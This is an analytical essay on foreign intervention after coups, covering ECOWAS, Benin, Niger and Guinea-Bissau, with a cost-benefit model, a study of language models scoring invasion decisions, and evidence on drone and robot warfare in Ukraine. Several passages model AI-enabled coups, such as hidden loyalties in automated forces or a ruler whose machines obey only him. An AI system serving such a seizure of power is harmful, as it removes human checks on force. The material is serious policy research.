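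It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Mali and Burkina Faso were fighting insurgencies and could not have sent many soldiers, so their promise probably changed the politics of the operation more than the military balance. Their involvement would have turned the rescue of an elected president into a regional war. The pressure also helped the junta at home. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the sanctions and border closure drew public criticism within Niger, and the junta deepened its ties with Russia and forced American troops to leave.

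The failed threat also hurt ECOWAS. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso formed the Alliance of Sahel States and, in January 2025, left the bloc. After Bazoum's overthrow, future juntas had less reason to fear an ECOWAS ultimatum than they had after Jammeh's exile. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that threats succeed only when backed by action, often the deployment of ground troops, which ECOWAS never sent to Niger.

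### Benin, where help arrived within hours

On 7 December 2025 soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked the home of President Patrice Talon in Cotonou, Benin's largest city, and the homes of senior officers. They used the method Naunihal Singh describes, announcing on national television that they had overthrown Talon.

The coup attempt in Benin collapsed within hours. President Talon escaped capture, defenders repelled an attack on the presidential palace, and loyal forces kept control of the most important institutions. His government asked for help, and Nigerian aircraft bombed the plotters' positions the same day. France supplied intelligence, and ECOWAS ordered a standby force to Benin with soldiers from Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone and Ivory Coast. Tigri, the coup's leader, fled to neighbouring Togo.

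Tinubu was president of Nigeria during both crises and chaired ECOWAS during the first, so a change of leader or a new attitude to coups is unlikely to explain why he decided differently. In Benin, the president was free and could ask for help, the army was mostly resisting already, and the targets were a short flight from Lagos. No other state had promised to defend the plotters. Nigeria could strike from the air, and ground troops only had to secure a victory that others had nearly won.

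That makes it hard to credit the intervention with the outcome. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that outsiders may step into a coup that would have failed on its own, and Benin could be an example. The air strikes may have shortened the fighting and discouraged wavering soldiers from joining Tigri. But if the plotters had captured Talon in the first hour, as the guards in Niger captured Bazoum, Nigeria would have had to decide whether to strike while they held him.

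The rescue also helped Talon's government more than it helped democracy. He stepped down at the end of his second term, as the constitution required, and his finance minister, Romuald Wadagni, won the April 2026 election with 94 per cent of the vote. International observers said the election was neither free nor fair.

An AI-enabled coup could resemble either case. If a hidden loyalty turned the whole automated force against the government at once, foreign aircraft would have no loyal units to support, and outsiders would face the same situation as in Niger. If hackers took over only some of the machines, the rest might hold out long enough for help to arrive. If the president himself carried out the coup, he would still hold the kind of office that let Talon call on friendly governments.

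### Guinea-Bissau, where there was nobody to restore

Eleven days before the attempt in Benin, soldiers in Guinea-Bissau arrested President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and took power. Like the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau is a small coastal country that borders Senegal and has a much weaker army than its neighbours, which ought to make intervention easier. ECOWAS nevertheless sent no force to remove the junta.

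In Guinea-Bissau, outside powers had no obvious president to restore. The country had held an election three days before the coup, and the army stepped in before officials could announce the result. EnQuête+'s *La Guinée-Bissau et la CEDEAO au bord d'une escalade diplomatique* (2026) recounts that Embaló and his main opponent, Fernando Dias, both claimed to have won. Embaló announced the coup himself, and PressAfrik's *Guinée-Bissau* reports that the opposition and civil society suspected him of arranging it to avoid defeat, which he has always denied. An army sent to restore the constitution would have had to choose between Embaló and Dias without knowing who had won.

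A year later the junta was still in charge. On 26 November 2026, ten days before the elections that were meant to return the country to civilian rule, its leader, General Horta N'Tam, postponed them for two years. ECOWAS called the decision unilateral, expressed deep concern and asked him to reconsider, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La CEDEAO demande de revoir la transition prolongée et sollicite le Sénégal* (2026). It said it was willing to help with the technical and financial difficulties he had cited, and it relied on Senegal to mediate. allAfrica's *L'UA exhorte les autorités à «reconsidérer» le calendrier* (2026) reports that the African Union, which suspended Guinea-Bissau after the coup, also asked for a new timetable.

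Military weakness is therefore not enough to bring an intervention. A ruler who wanted to avoid the Gambian outcome could take over before a vote count finished, or confuse the count so thoroughly that no rival could claim a clear mandate. AI that could forge evidence and flood a country with conflicting claims would make this easier. Such confusion also affects foreign governments, which need a reason to choose one claimant over another.

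### What the law allows

The UN Charter bans the use of force in Article 2(4), with exceptions for self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. Consent can also make an intervention lawful, and it is the remaining argument in the Gambian case. A coup alone meets none of these conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN system generally treats coups as internal matters unless they threaten international peace.

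The Security Council's authorisation of force was clearest in Haiti. In July 1994 Resolution 940 allowed a multinational force to use "all necessary means" to remove the military leaders, wording the Council later left out in the Gambian case. The legal basis was less clear in Sierra Leone. The Council had imposed an oil and arms embargo and allowed ECOWAS to enforce it, but had not authorised an attack on Freetown. Kabbah, whom other governments still recognised, wanted the intervention, and the Council afterwards welcomed the end of the junta's rule.

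The legal case for intervening in Benin rested on consent and was straightforward, because Talon's government was recognised, was still functioning, and asked for help. The case in Niger was more doubtful. Most governments still recognised Bazoum, and while he was a prisoner the *Washington Post* published an appeal in which he asked the United States and the rest of the world to help restore constitutional order. However, he did not explicitly ask for an invasion. Lawyers also disagree about whether a president who has lost control of the country can still invite foreign troops into it.

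Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty gives the organisation the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. It does not mention coups. In 2003 members adopted an amendment that would add serious threats to legitimate order, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. The treaty also allows a member to request intervention, but this again requires a government that can ask.

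ECOWAS rules go further. Article 25 of the bloc's 1999 protocol on conflict prevention and security lets it act, including by sending troops, when a democratically elected government is overthrown or faces an attempted overthrow. Niger fits this closely. But this is a regional rule, so the dispute over Article 53 of the UN Charter applies here too. In 2023 the African Union's Peace and Security Council took note of the ECOWAS plan and asked for a study of its consequences, which left the dispute unresolved.

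The rules offer little guidance on self-coups carried out with machines. Article 25 would apply if an AI company's executive used robots to overthrow an elected president. Whether it applies to an elected president who uses robots to shut down parliament is less clear, although the article also lets the ECOWAS security council act in any other situation it chooses. That president's government would still be the recognised one for some time, so he could lawfully invite foreign troops to protect him.

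The legal differences between these cases do not explain the outcomes very well. ECOWAS had a better mandate on paper in Niger than the African Union had in Anjouan, but it did not intervene. Rules that take less effort to enforce also go unenforced. African Union and ECOWAS agreements give coup leaders six months to restore constitutional order, through elections in which they may not stand, or face sanctions. Guinea's coup leader ruled for four years, then stood for election and won. The law seems to have only a small effect, mainly by making it easier for a willing government to gather allies and defend its decision at home.

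### Troops that came to save the ruler

Foreign armies also intervene on the ruler's side. In February 2011 mass protests broke out in Bahrain, a small island kingdom in the Gulf. A month later about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police officers from the United Arab Emirates arrived at the government's invitation. They guarded important sites while Bahrain's own forces cleared the protesters out of the capital. The ruling family is still in power.

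Protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned violent in the first days of January 2022. On 5 January the president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, asked for help from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, and troops began arriving the next day. About 2,500 troops, most of them Russian, guarded airports and other facilities while Kazakh forces put down the unrest. They left within two weeks.

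In both countries the foreign troops did little or none of the shooting. Their arrival freed local units to operate in the streets and showed any wavering officials that the ruler had a powerful ally. Foreign troops had the opposite effect on officials in the Gambia.

Outside powers rescuing a ruler also have practical advantages over those trying to remove one. The government can lawfully invite them in, open its airports to them, and supply intelligence and fuel. That helps explain why outsiders reached Kazakhstan in a day and Benin within hours but took years to land in Haiti.

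Russian troops went further in Niger in 2026, joining the fight against a mutiny. Around midnight on 28 August soldiers seized an air base at the airport in Niamey, the capital, took some of their colleagues hostage and fired near the presidential palace. allAfrica's *Niger Junta Still in Control, but Situation Remains Tense* reports that they declared in a statement that Tchiani was no longer head of state. They outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake the base. In Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, a New York think tank, says that it was unclear who was in control until Africa Corps, a force under the Russian defence ministry, joined in with ground troops and aircraft. The article puts the whole Africa Corps contingent in Niger at only 200 to 300 people.

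Mali, Burkina Faso and Algeria quickly declared their full support for the junta, though Algeria had condemned the coup against Bazoum three years earlier. Turkey expressed solidarity and called for restraint. Foreign governments had become used to Tchiani, and hardly any had a reason to prefer a group of unknown junior soldiers.

The causes of the mutiny were largely military. Many of the mutineers came from units fighting jihadist groups near the borders, where Niger's army had been losing men. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) describes armed forces divided between a presidential guard, which has the best equipment and the safest postings, and everyone else. Purging generals does little to calm the soldiers at the front, who are the angry ones. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, argues in allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires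 leurs promesses* (2026) that the juntas of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, are caught in a cycle. They took power by promising security, failed to deliver it, and now face revolts from the troops who suffer the losses.

Africa Corps may be the nearest thing any current ruler has to an automated force. Nasr said that it is easier for a foreign force to go all the way in repressing a revolt. Nathaniel Powell, an analyst at the consultancy Oxford Analytica, said in Boston 25 News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* that foreign guards have "no local interests that could compete for their loyalty". He added that plotters may be deterred if they think such guards fight better than the national army. Machines would share these advantages, and using them at the front as well would remove the grievance that produced the mutiny.

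But the Russians in Niamey were protecting the junta because Moscow found it useful. Tchiani's government had to ask for their help, and Moscow could have refused or set conditions. A ruler whose machines obeyed only him would not need another government's protection, unless he relied on a foreign supplier to keep them running.

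## Why would AI-armed states attack such a regime, and why would they stay out?

President Tinubu of Nigeria bombed the plotters in Benin within hours but never attacked the junta in Niger. Both times he had to judge what victory would be worth, how likely it was and what the attempt would cost. Scholars who treat war as a rational choice reduce this to one comparison. On their view, as Lin-Greenberg (2022) summarises it in *Wargame of Drones*, states fight as long as they expect the benefits of victory to exceed the cost of fighting. Put as an inequality, a government attacks if

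p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success compared with leaving the regime alone, and C is the cost, which the attacker pays whether or not it wins. Nobody can measure these quantities for a regime that has never existed. But the inequality makes it easier to see which of them an automated force would change, and in which direction.

### What a victory would be worth

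The most direct motive is fear of what the ruler might do with his weapons, since no parliament or general could stop him from using them. This fear could motivate an attack even if it were mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that governments might consider preventive war because they believe a rival is about to gain a decisive lead through AI, even if no such lead is technically possible.

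American policy towards Venezuela in 2025 shows how a security argument can strengthen the case for removing a ruler. *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2025) describes how officials disagreed for months about whether to bargain with the country's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, or remove him. Those who favoured bargaining were winning until July, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio stopped justifying Maduro's removal mainly on grounds of democracy and began calling him a drug trafficker who threatened homeland security. Yet the US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that only 8 per cent of the cocaine bound for the United States passed through Venezuela. The security argument would be much easier to win against a ruler with a drone army.

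Outsiders may also want to protect the regime's people, or the neighbours who take in its refugees. In *How to Topple Maduro* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Elliott Abrams, an envoy for Venezuela in the first Trump administration, argued that removing Maduro would help Venezuelans and nearby countries, and would also serve the United States, which could not end mass migration or drug trafficking while he stayed. Downes and O'Rourke see no clear reason to believe that regime change would reduce emigration, and warn that destabilising the regime further might produce more refugees.

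Abrams also worried about the example Trump would set by sending a fleet and then leaving Maduro in office. Maduro, he wrote, would look like the survivor who had beaten Trump. A successful AI-enabled coup would set a different example, showing ambitious generals and company executives everywhere that it could be done, so most governments would have reason to want such coups to fail. But they would all benefit from a coup's failure whether or not they had helped, so each would prefer that somebody else did the fighting.

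The last motive, acquiring the regime's army, hardly existed in earlier cases such as the Gambia. An attacker who captured the regime's means of command might have a working automated army the next day, along with the factories and data centres that support it, because machines may only need new instructions, whereas soldiers who surrender have to be persuaded to switch sides.

The regime's machines might be hard to capture intact. Heavy fighting would destroy many of them, and a careful ruler would design them to erase their software if anyone else tried to command them. An attacker with hacking tools good enough to take them over intact would also lose little in the war. Having both advantages would make it the most dangerous neighbour a small automated regime could have.

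A ruler can sometimes avoid a war by offering the attacker part of what it wants. Downes and O'Rourke cite a report that Maduro offered American companies all of Venezuela's existing and future oil and gold projects, which they call arguably the most generous package an adversary had offered Washington in decades, but the offer did not save him. A ruler with automated forces could make a similar offer of minerals or computing power, but he could not hand over control of his army without giving up what kept him in power.

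Another outside government might tolerate a small regime's drone army but not its capture by a large rival. That government could protect the regime or try to capture the army first.

### What would keep them out

An invasion needs a large force even when the defenders are weak. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2025 that a ground invasion of Venezuela would take at least 50,000 troops. The United States sent more than three times as many to Iraq in 2003, and Downes and O'Rourke point out that it still could not control the country, which is half Venezuela's size.

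Retaliation can cause harm well beyond the battlefield. *Iran may be a turning point for US regime change objectives*, by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, compares two American operations in 2026. No Americans died in the capture of Maduro, and his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, began repairing relations with Washington. In Iran, American and Israeli forces killed the Supreme Leader, but his son, another hard-liner, succeeded him. Early in the war, seven American service members had died and hundreds had been injured. Iranian retaliation also did serious political damage to the United States and its allies, and oil prices jumped.

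Some of the retaliation came from outside Iran. ACLED (2026) described Hezbollah fighting Israel from Lebanon, the Houthis occasionally disturbing shipping off Yemen, and Iraqi militias attacking American infrastructure and personnel. A newly established automated regime would probably have no such allies, though it could try to use long-range drones or cyber-attacks instead.

Even weak patrons can help deter an attack, as Mali and Burkina Faso did for Niger's junta in 2023. A great power that promised to defend an automated regime would deter attackers far more effectively, even if outsiders thought it quite unlikely to keep its promise.

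Voters may also object. Downes and O'Rourke cite a YouGov poll from September 2025 in which 62 per cent of American adults opposed invading Venezuela and 53 per cent opposed using force to overthrow Maduro. They were almost evenly divided on sending navy ships to the area, with 38 per cent against and 36 per cent in favour. Opposition grew with the size of the proposed action, which fits the idea that people dislike the expected losses more than the aim. Trump still seized Maduro a few months later, in an operation small enough to finish before opposition could build. ACLED expected the longer war in Iran to reduce the domestic appetite for further interventions, at least until the mid-term elections of November 2026.

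### Who would govern afterwards

Downes and O'Rourke argue that governments planning to overthrow a regime concentrate on toppling it and give little thought to what comes next. Napoleon III believed Mexican exiles who told him in the 1860s that their countrymen would welcome an Austrian archduke as emperor. The Bush administration believed similar assurances from the Iraqi exile Ahmed Chalabi, and both governments ended up fighting insurgencies.

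In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) analysed 70 twentieth-century cases in which foreigners replaced a country's regime, and asked whether the country then became more democratic. Interveners tend to pick weak, poor countries, which would be unlikely to become democracies anyway. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, their International Security policy brief on the research, therefore compares the targets with similar states that foreigners had left alone. On average, intervention brought little democratic gain. Democracies were no better than dictatorships at making the targets more democratic, and the United States was no better than other democracies.

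Interventions did better than average under a few conditions. Sponsoring elections and building institutions worked where the country was already economically developed, had few ethnic divisions and had some experience of representative government, as in West Germany and Japan after 1945, but did little elsewhere. Removing only the leader was the least promising approach. The best results came from restoring a recent democracy, as in France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1945, although Downes and Monten add that we can learn little from these cases about creating a democracy where none existed.

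An established democracy taken over in an AI-enabled coup would resemble France and Belgium in this respect. Outsiders who intervened soon after the coup would find parties, judges and officials who remembered how the old system worked. A poor country with no democratic history would be easier to invade but much harder to leave in good order.

Downes later extended the count to about 120 imposed regime changes between 1816 and 2008. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) finds that they make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and do not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and the target. More than 40 per cent of the target countries have a civil war within ten years, according to his essay in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Some of these wars would have happened anyway, since unstable countries attract intervention, but *Catastrophic Success* attributes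 part of the effect to the intervention itself. Nearly half of foreign-installed leaders later lose power by force. Interveners also often fail to gain a friendly government. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, by Downes and O'Rourke, finds that regime change damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them.

Secret methods have a worse record. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, studied 64 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. Support for foreign dissidents toppled the target in only about one case in ten. Coups succeeded more often, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, but Guatemala then had a 36-year civil war that killed an estimated 200,000 people. The United States made at least 18 covert attempts in Latin America, and none produced a stable, pro-American democracy. Failed attempts also made armed clashes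 with the target more likely and raised the risk that the regime would kill large numbers of its own civilians.

None of these regimes had an automated force, and one cause of the bad outcomes might not apply to a regime that did. A review of Downes's book published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that the results are especially bad when the target's army disintegrates. In Iraq, soldiers who had scattered instead of surrendering later supplied many of the insurgency's fighters. Defeated drones would not join an insurgency out of resentment, but people with grievances could get hold of them, and a vindictive ruler could program them to keep fighting after his capture.

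If the victor used the captured machines to police the country, the machines would also protect the new leader from being overthrown, as many of his predecessors were. But then his government, like the old regime, would not need its people's support.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose that a foreign government values the removal of the regime at 100. All the figures here are invented and the units are arbitrary.

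| Who fights | Chance of success | Chance × value | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on both sides, and the regime's soldiers defect | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | Attack |
| Soldiers attack, and machines defend without defecting | 0.6 | 60 | 70 | Stay out |
| Machines attack and machines defend | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | Attack |

An attack on an ordinary weak dictator is easy to justify, as in the Gambia. If none of the regime's forces defect, the attacker is less likely to win and has to fight its way in, so it stays out. If the attacker also loses machines instead of soldiers, its cost falls from 70 to 40 and it attacks, even though it is no more likely to win.

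The automated defence has to both lower the attacker's chance of success and raise the cost of attacking. The attack would still be worthwhile if the defence reduced the chance of success to 0.6 but left the cost at 10, or if it raised the cost to 70 but left the chance at 0.9. So a ruler whose machines can only inflict losses, or only hold the capital, may fail to deter a determined opponent.

Dividing the cost by the value gives the lowest chance of success that an attacker will accept. In the example this is 0.1 against the weak dictator, 0.7 when soldiers attack machines, and 0.4 when machines attack machines. An attack that costs little can therefore be attractive even when it will probably fail. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, defends regime change on these grounds, arguing that attempts can serve the national interest if the successes "result in big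 payoffs". The same logic may explain why the United States kept backing dissidents who won one time in ten. Backing them cost it little, and other people suffered most of the harm when they failed.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the decisions:

- If capturing a working automated army adds 20 to the value of winning, then 0.6 × 120 is 72, and the attacker goes in even with soldiers at a cost of 70.
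- If governing the country afterwards costs 40, which the attacker pays only if it wins, then success is worth only 60. The expected gain is 36, and an attacker with machines stays out.
- If there is one chance in ten of a war with a patron that would cost 300, the expected cost rises by 30. It reaches 70 for the attacker with machines, which again stays out.

The inequality treats the government as a single person who knows the odds. Real leaders have to guess, and their guesses may be worse for an automated regime than for an ordinary one, because few insiders would be left to defect and explain how its defences work. Leaders also bear only part of a war's losses themselves, so a president who expects a quick success to help him at home may intervene even when his country would be better off staying out.

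### Do uncrewed forces make leaders readier to fight?

In the example, the outcome depends on the cost falling from 70 to 40 when machines replace the attacker's soldiers. Researchers have no automated invasions to study, but they have examined how people make decisions about drones.

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, cites several earlier studies which find that American presidents, security officials and the public all support sending drones more readily than crewed aircraft. He studies what happens after the drones are sent. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

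The two incidents differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with wargames. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams of three to five. Each team had half an hour to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, while three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

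All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the teams that lost a drone did. Two of those three also sent forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator," whereas an army colonel whose team had lost a crew announced that the gloves were off.

Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

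Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make leaders use force more often, but that the resulting clashes are less likely to escalate. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says this applies mainly to crises short of war. He also describes a moral hazard, where leaders who think drones are cheap may get into more confrontations.

The evidence that machines lower the threshold for using force applies better to a war against an automated regime than the evidence that they limit escalation. An American officer can accept the loss of a Predator without escalating, but a ruler whom foreign machines are trying to overthrow will lose everything if they succeed, even if they carry few people or none. Restraint would be more likely before the war, when outsiders could fly drones over the country to map its defences and the ruler could shoot them down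 without either side feeling obliged to go further.

According to a profile of Lin-Greenberg published by MIT, security experts are more likely to retaliate when an error by a rival's AI kills their troops than when a human analyst makes the mistake. He suspects they are angry that the rival left a life-and-death decision to a machine. An automated border defence that mistakenly killed a foreign patrol could therefore give the regime's neighbours more reason to attack than if human guards had made the same mistake.

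There are good reasons to doubt that uncrewed forces would make an invasion politically easy. The teams that lost drones still worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if it happened again. Several players were reluctant to bomb Katunia because they might kill people there, and sending robots does not remove that risk. Lin-Greenberg also notes that some studies find the public cares more about a war's purpose and the chance of winning than about casualties. The Iran war caused political trouble even though only seven Americans died, partly because of retaliation against allies and the price of oil.

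These objections concern how much machines would reduce the attacker's costs. In the invented example, the attacker stays out unless machines remove more than 10 of the 70 units of cost. That would be easy if most of the 70 came from soldiers' deaths, but replacing soldiers would hardly matter if nearly all of it came from retaliation, money and the reaction of other states. The share that comes from soldiers' deaths probably depends on the size of the operation. In a short raid, a president may worry mainly about the lives of a few dozen soldiers, while a long occupation brings many other costs.

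### Asking language models whether to invade

AI may affect whether states go to war as well as how they fight. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect existing systems to influence decisions to go to war by triggering automated self-defence and by giving human leaders predictions or recommendations. They worry less about machines escaping control than about leaders deferring to advice that only appears to come from careful judgement.

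In *The Prompt War* (2025), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, tested what such advice might look like. He had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, play the leader of a nuclear-armed power whose advisers had presented a plan to use force. The model had to give a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Chupilkin used a conjoint experiment, changing a few details of the text between prompts to measure the effect of each.

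Chupilkin wrote five scenarios: a preemptive war, a humanitarian intervention, a war over a sphere of influence, an attack on a breakaway island, and the defence of a partner. Each had seven details that could be set low or high, which gives 128 combinations per scenario and 640 versions in all. He ran each version 100 times, for 64,000 answers in total. The table shows the average change in the score when each detail moved from low to high.

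| Detail | Low and high values | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25 or 65 per cent | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | At most 30 or at least 70 per cent | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited or universal | −8.9 |
| Attacker's military deaths | At most 1,000 or at least 10,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic shock | At most 2 or at least 5 per cent of GDP | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | At most 5,000 or at least 10,000 | −5.7 |
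| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year or closing soon | +1.1 |

The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Defending a partner scored highest, at 43. The preemptive war scored 33. It is the closest to an attack on a feared small regime, since its target may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction.

Chupilkin describes each cost as having about half the effect of domestic support or the chance of victory, but in his own estimates the share is between a fifth and two-fifths. Together, the four costs lowered the score by 29 points, slightly more than high domestic support added. Costs also had a larger effect when support was high. Heavy military deaths then lowered the score by 10 points, compared with 5 when support was low. Chupilkin finds this surprising because he expects human leaders with public backing to care less about casualties. His explanation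 is that low support already lowers the score so much that little else can affect it.

Under the inequality, these scores favour the defender. An automated defence that cut the chance of a quick victory from 70 to 30 per cent would lower the score by about 23 points, while an attacker who used machines to cut its own deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 would raise it by fewer than 8. But the size of each effect depends on the values Chupilkin chose. Military deaths rise tenfold between the low and high versions and civilian deaths only double, so we cannot conclude from the table that the model gives less weight to civilian deaths. No version had zero military deaths, as a fully automated attack would.

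Every scenario also ends by asking whether the leader orders an invasion of Country B, a question that does not fit two of them. In the partner scenario, Country B is the ally the leader has been asked to defend, and the humanitarian plan involves no ground troops. The model probably processed the question as intended, but the high score for defending a partner is hard to interpret.

Chupilkin then gave the sphere-of-influence scenario to four more models and called the results remarkably consistent. Domestic support raised the score for willingness to invade in all five models, but by very different amounts, and a higher chance of victory lowered it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window of opportunity raised Claude's score by 19 points but had no clear effect on GPT-4o mini in this scenario.

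The experiment cannot show what governments would do. A single model read a short text and gave a number, with no allies to consult, no legislature to persuade, no enemy who could respond and nothing to lose if it was wrong. The scenarios resemble Iraq, Libya, Ukraine and Taiwan, so the models' answers may partly reflect what people have written about them. Newer models have since replaced all five, and Chupilkin did not test whether a human leader would follow such a score.

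If a government did follow such scores, its choice of model could matter more than the details of the crisis. In the sphere-of-influence scenario, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an average score of 2 and almost never went above 50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39 and went above 50 in more than a third of its answers.

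## Could automated defences stop an invasion or an air campaign?

Automated defences can deter by denial only if an attack on them would probably fail. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where machines on both sides now do much of the work that infantry, gunners and lorry drivers did when Russia invaded in 2022. But each army still has hundreds of thousands of soldiers, so neither is an automated force. Most of the published figures also come from Ukrainian officials and units, who want to impress their allies and their own public.

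### Drones as the main killers

Ukraine's defence ministry claims that drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). For September, the General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or wounded too badly to fight again, and attributed 32,739 of these casualties, about 70 per cent, to drones.

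Units film each hit, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, checks the videos. But units earn points for verified hits and spend them on new equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. Outside estimates are vaguer but broadly agree. The Czech report *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (Lidovky.cz, 2026) cites NATO sources who blame drones for most battlefield wounds and put Russian losses since September at about 50,000 killed and wounded a month.

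Drones have also changed how armies attack. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that the kill zone, the strip along the front where drones can hit almost anything that moves, had reached 20 kilometres, and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. A ruler with an automated force would hope to create such a strip along his borders and beaches.

A small number of people do much of this damage. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the Ukrainian military's drone branch, make up 2.5 per cent of its personnel and claim 35 per cent of its hits, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, says they killed or wounded 50,289 Russians between September and November and lost 82 of their own, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That comparison overstates what the drone crews achieved alone, because other Ukrainian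 units were holding the line in front of them, and the 82 does not include those units' dead.

Brovdi also reports that his crews flew 710,564 missions in the three months, or about 7,800 a day. Of those, 435,700 were strike missions, a little over two for each target hit. He puts the cost at 1,050 dollars for every Russian killed or wounded, but that cannot be the full cost. For 50,289 casualties, it comes to about 53 million dollars, or roughly 120 dollars per strike mission, so it probably leaves out many of the drones that missed or were aimed at something other than soldiers.

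### Robots that attack and hold ground

In December 2024 Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground robots and small explosive drones. Some robots watched the enemy, while others cleared mines or fired machine guns. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes what has followed as the first generation of robotic ground combat.

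By 2026 such attacks had become more ambitious. President Zelenskyy said in April that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. In early May, National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified position the same way, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). In July an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a machine gun to Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of the Black Sea coast, and released it to attack. Commandos had raided the same place in person two years earlier (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026).

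Robots have defended positions too. One tracked model with a heavy machine gun reportedly fought off Russian troops for 45 days at an undisclosed location, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). It responded to requests from command and observation posts, so it was not operating alone.

Robot attacks can also fail. Russian sources say that Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against positions near Lyman in late October and that Russian drones destroyed them all. Most reportedly carried grenade launchers and the rest explosives. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no Ukrainian confirmation of the number or the result. The deputy commander of NC13, a unit that specialises in robot assaults, told Reuters that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or building as an infantry team can. He added that Ukraine does not make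 enough of them to send in swarms (Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*).

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 ground robot missions in October, more than four times the January figure, and the vast majority were simple supply runs, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of robots, combat accounts for 2 per cent of the robots' tasks.

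Losses of ground robots are heavy. Bidochko describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre journey. An army can accept such losses because nobody dies with the robot. The losses don't seem to be counted very carefully, though. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that Ukraine gave that figure in November, while its General Staff's total for the whole war was 3,213.

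### The people behind the machines

NC13's robots kept soldiers out of the trenches, but people still had to drive, aim, load and repair them. When Reuters visited, operators in a command centre in the Kharkiv region were using game controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. Mechanics in a workshop near the front were preparing other robots to carry explosives.

AI now does part of the aiming. The robot that reportedly fought for 45 days can pick out soldiers more than 600 metres away, but a person steers it from a tablet. A robot company commander quoted by News Anyway says smaller teams can now coordinate systems that used to need more people, but that humans must supply the judgement.

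Repairs may be the harder part to automate. Ukraine has about 550 models of ground robot from 270 manufacturers, and a Ukrainian officer complained that they have different motors, power connectors and even bolts. Soldiers can improvise when parts don't match, but a machine that repaired other machines would probably need their designs to be far more standardised.

The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that infantry now do only a tenth of what they did before drones became a constant threat, and his corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with machines by the end of 2026. Even if the corps succeeds, a ruler with similar technology would still depend on thousands of operators, mechanics and factory workers, any of whom could refuse to work for him. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence of how cheap armed machines affect an attacker, but it provides almost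 no evidence about how a force that operates without people would perform.

### An army that cannot plot

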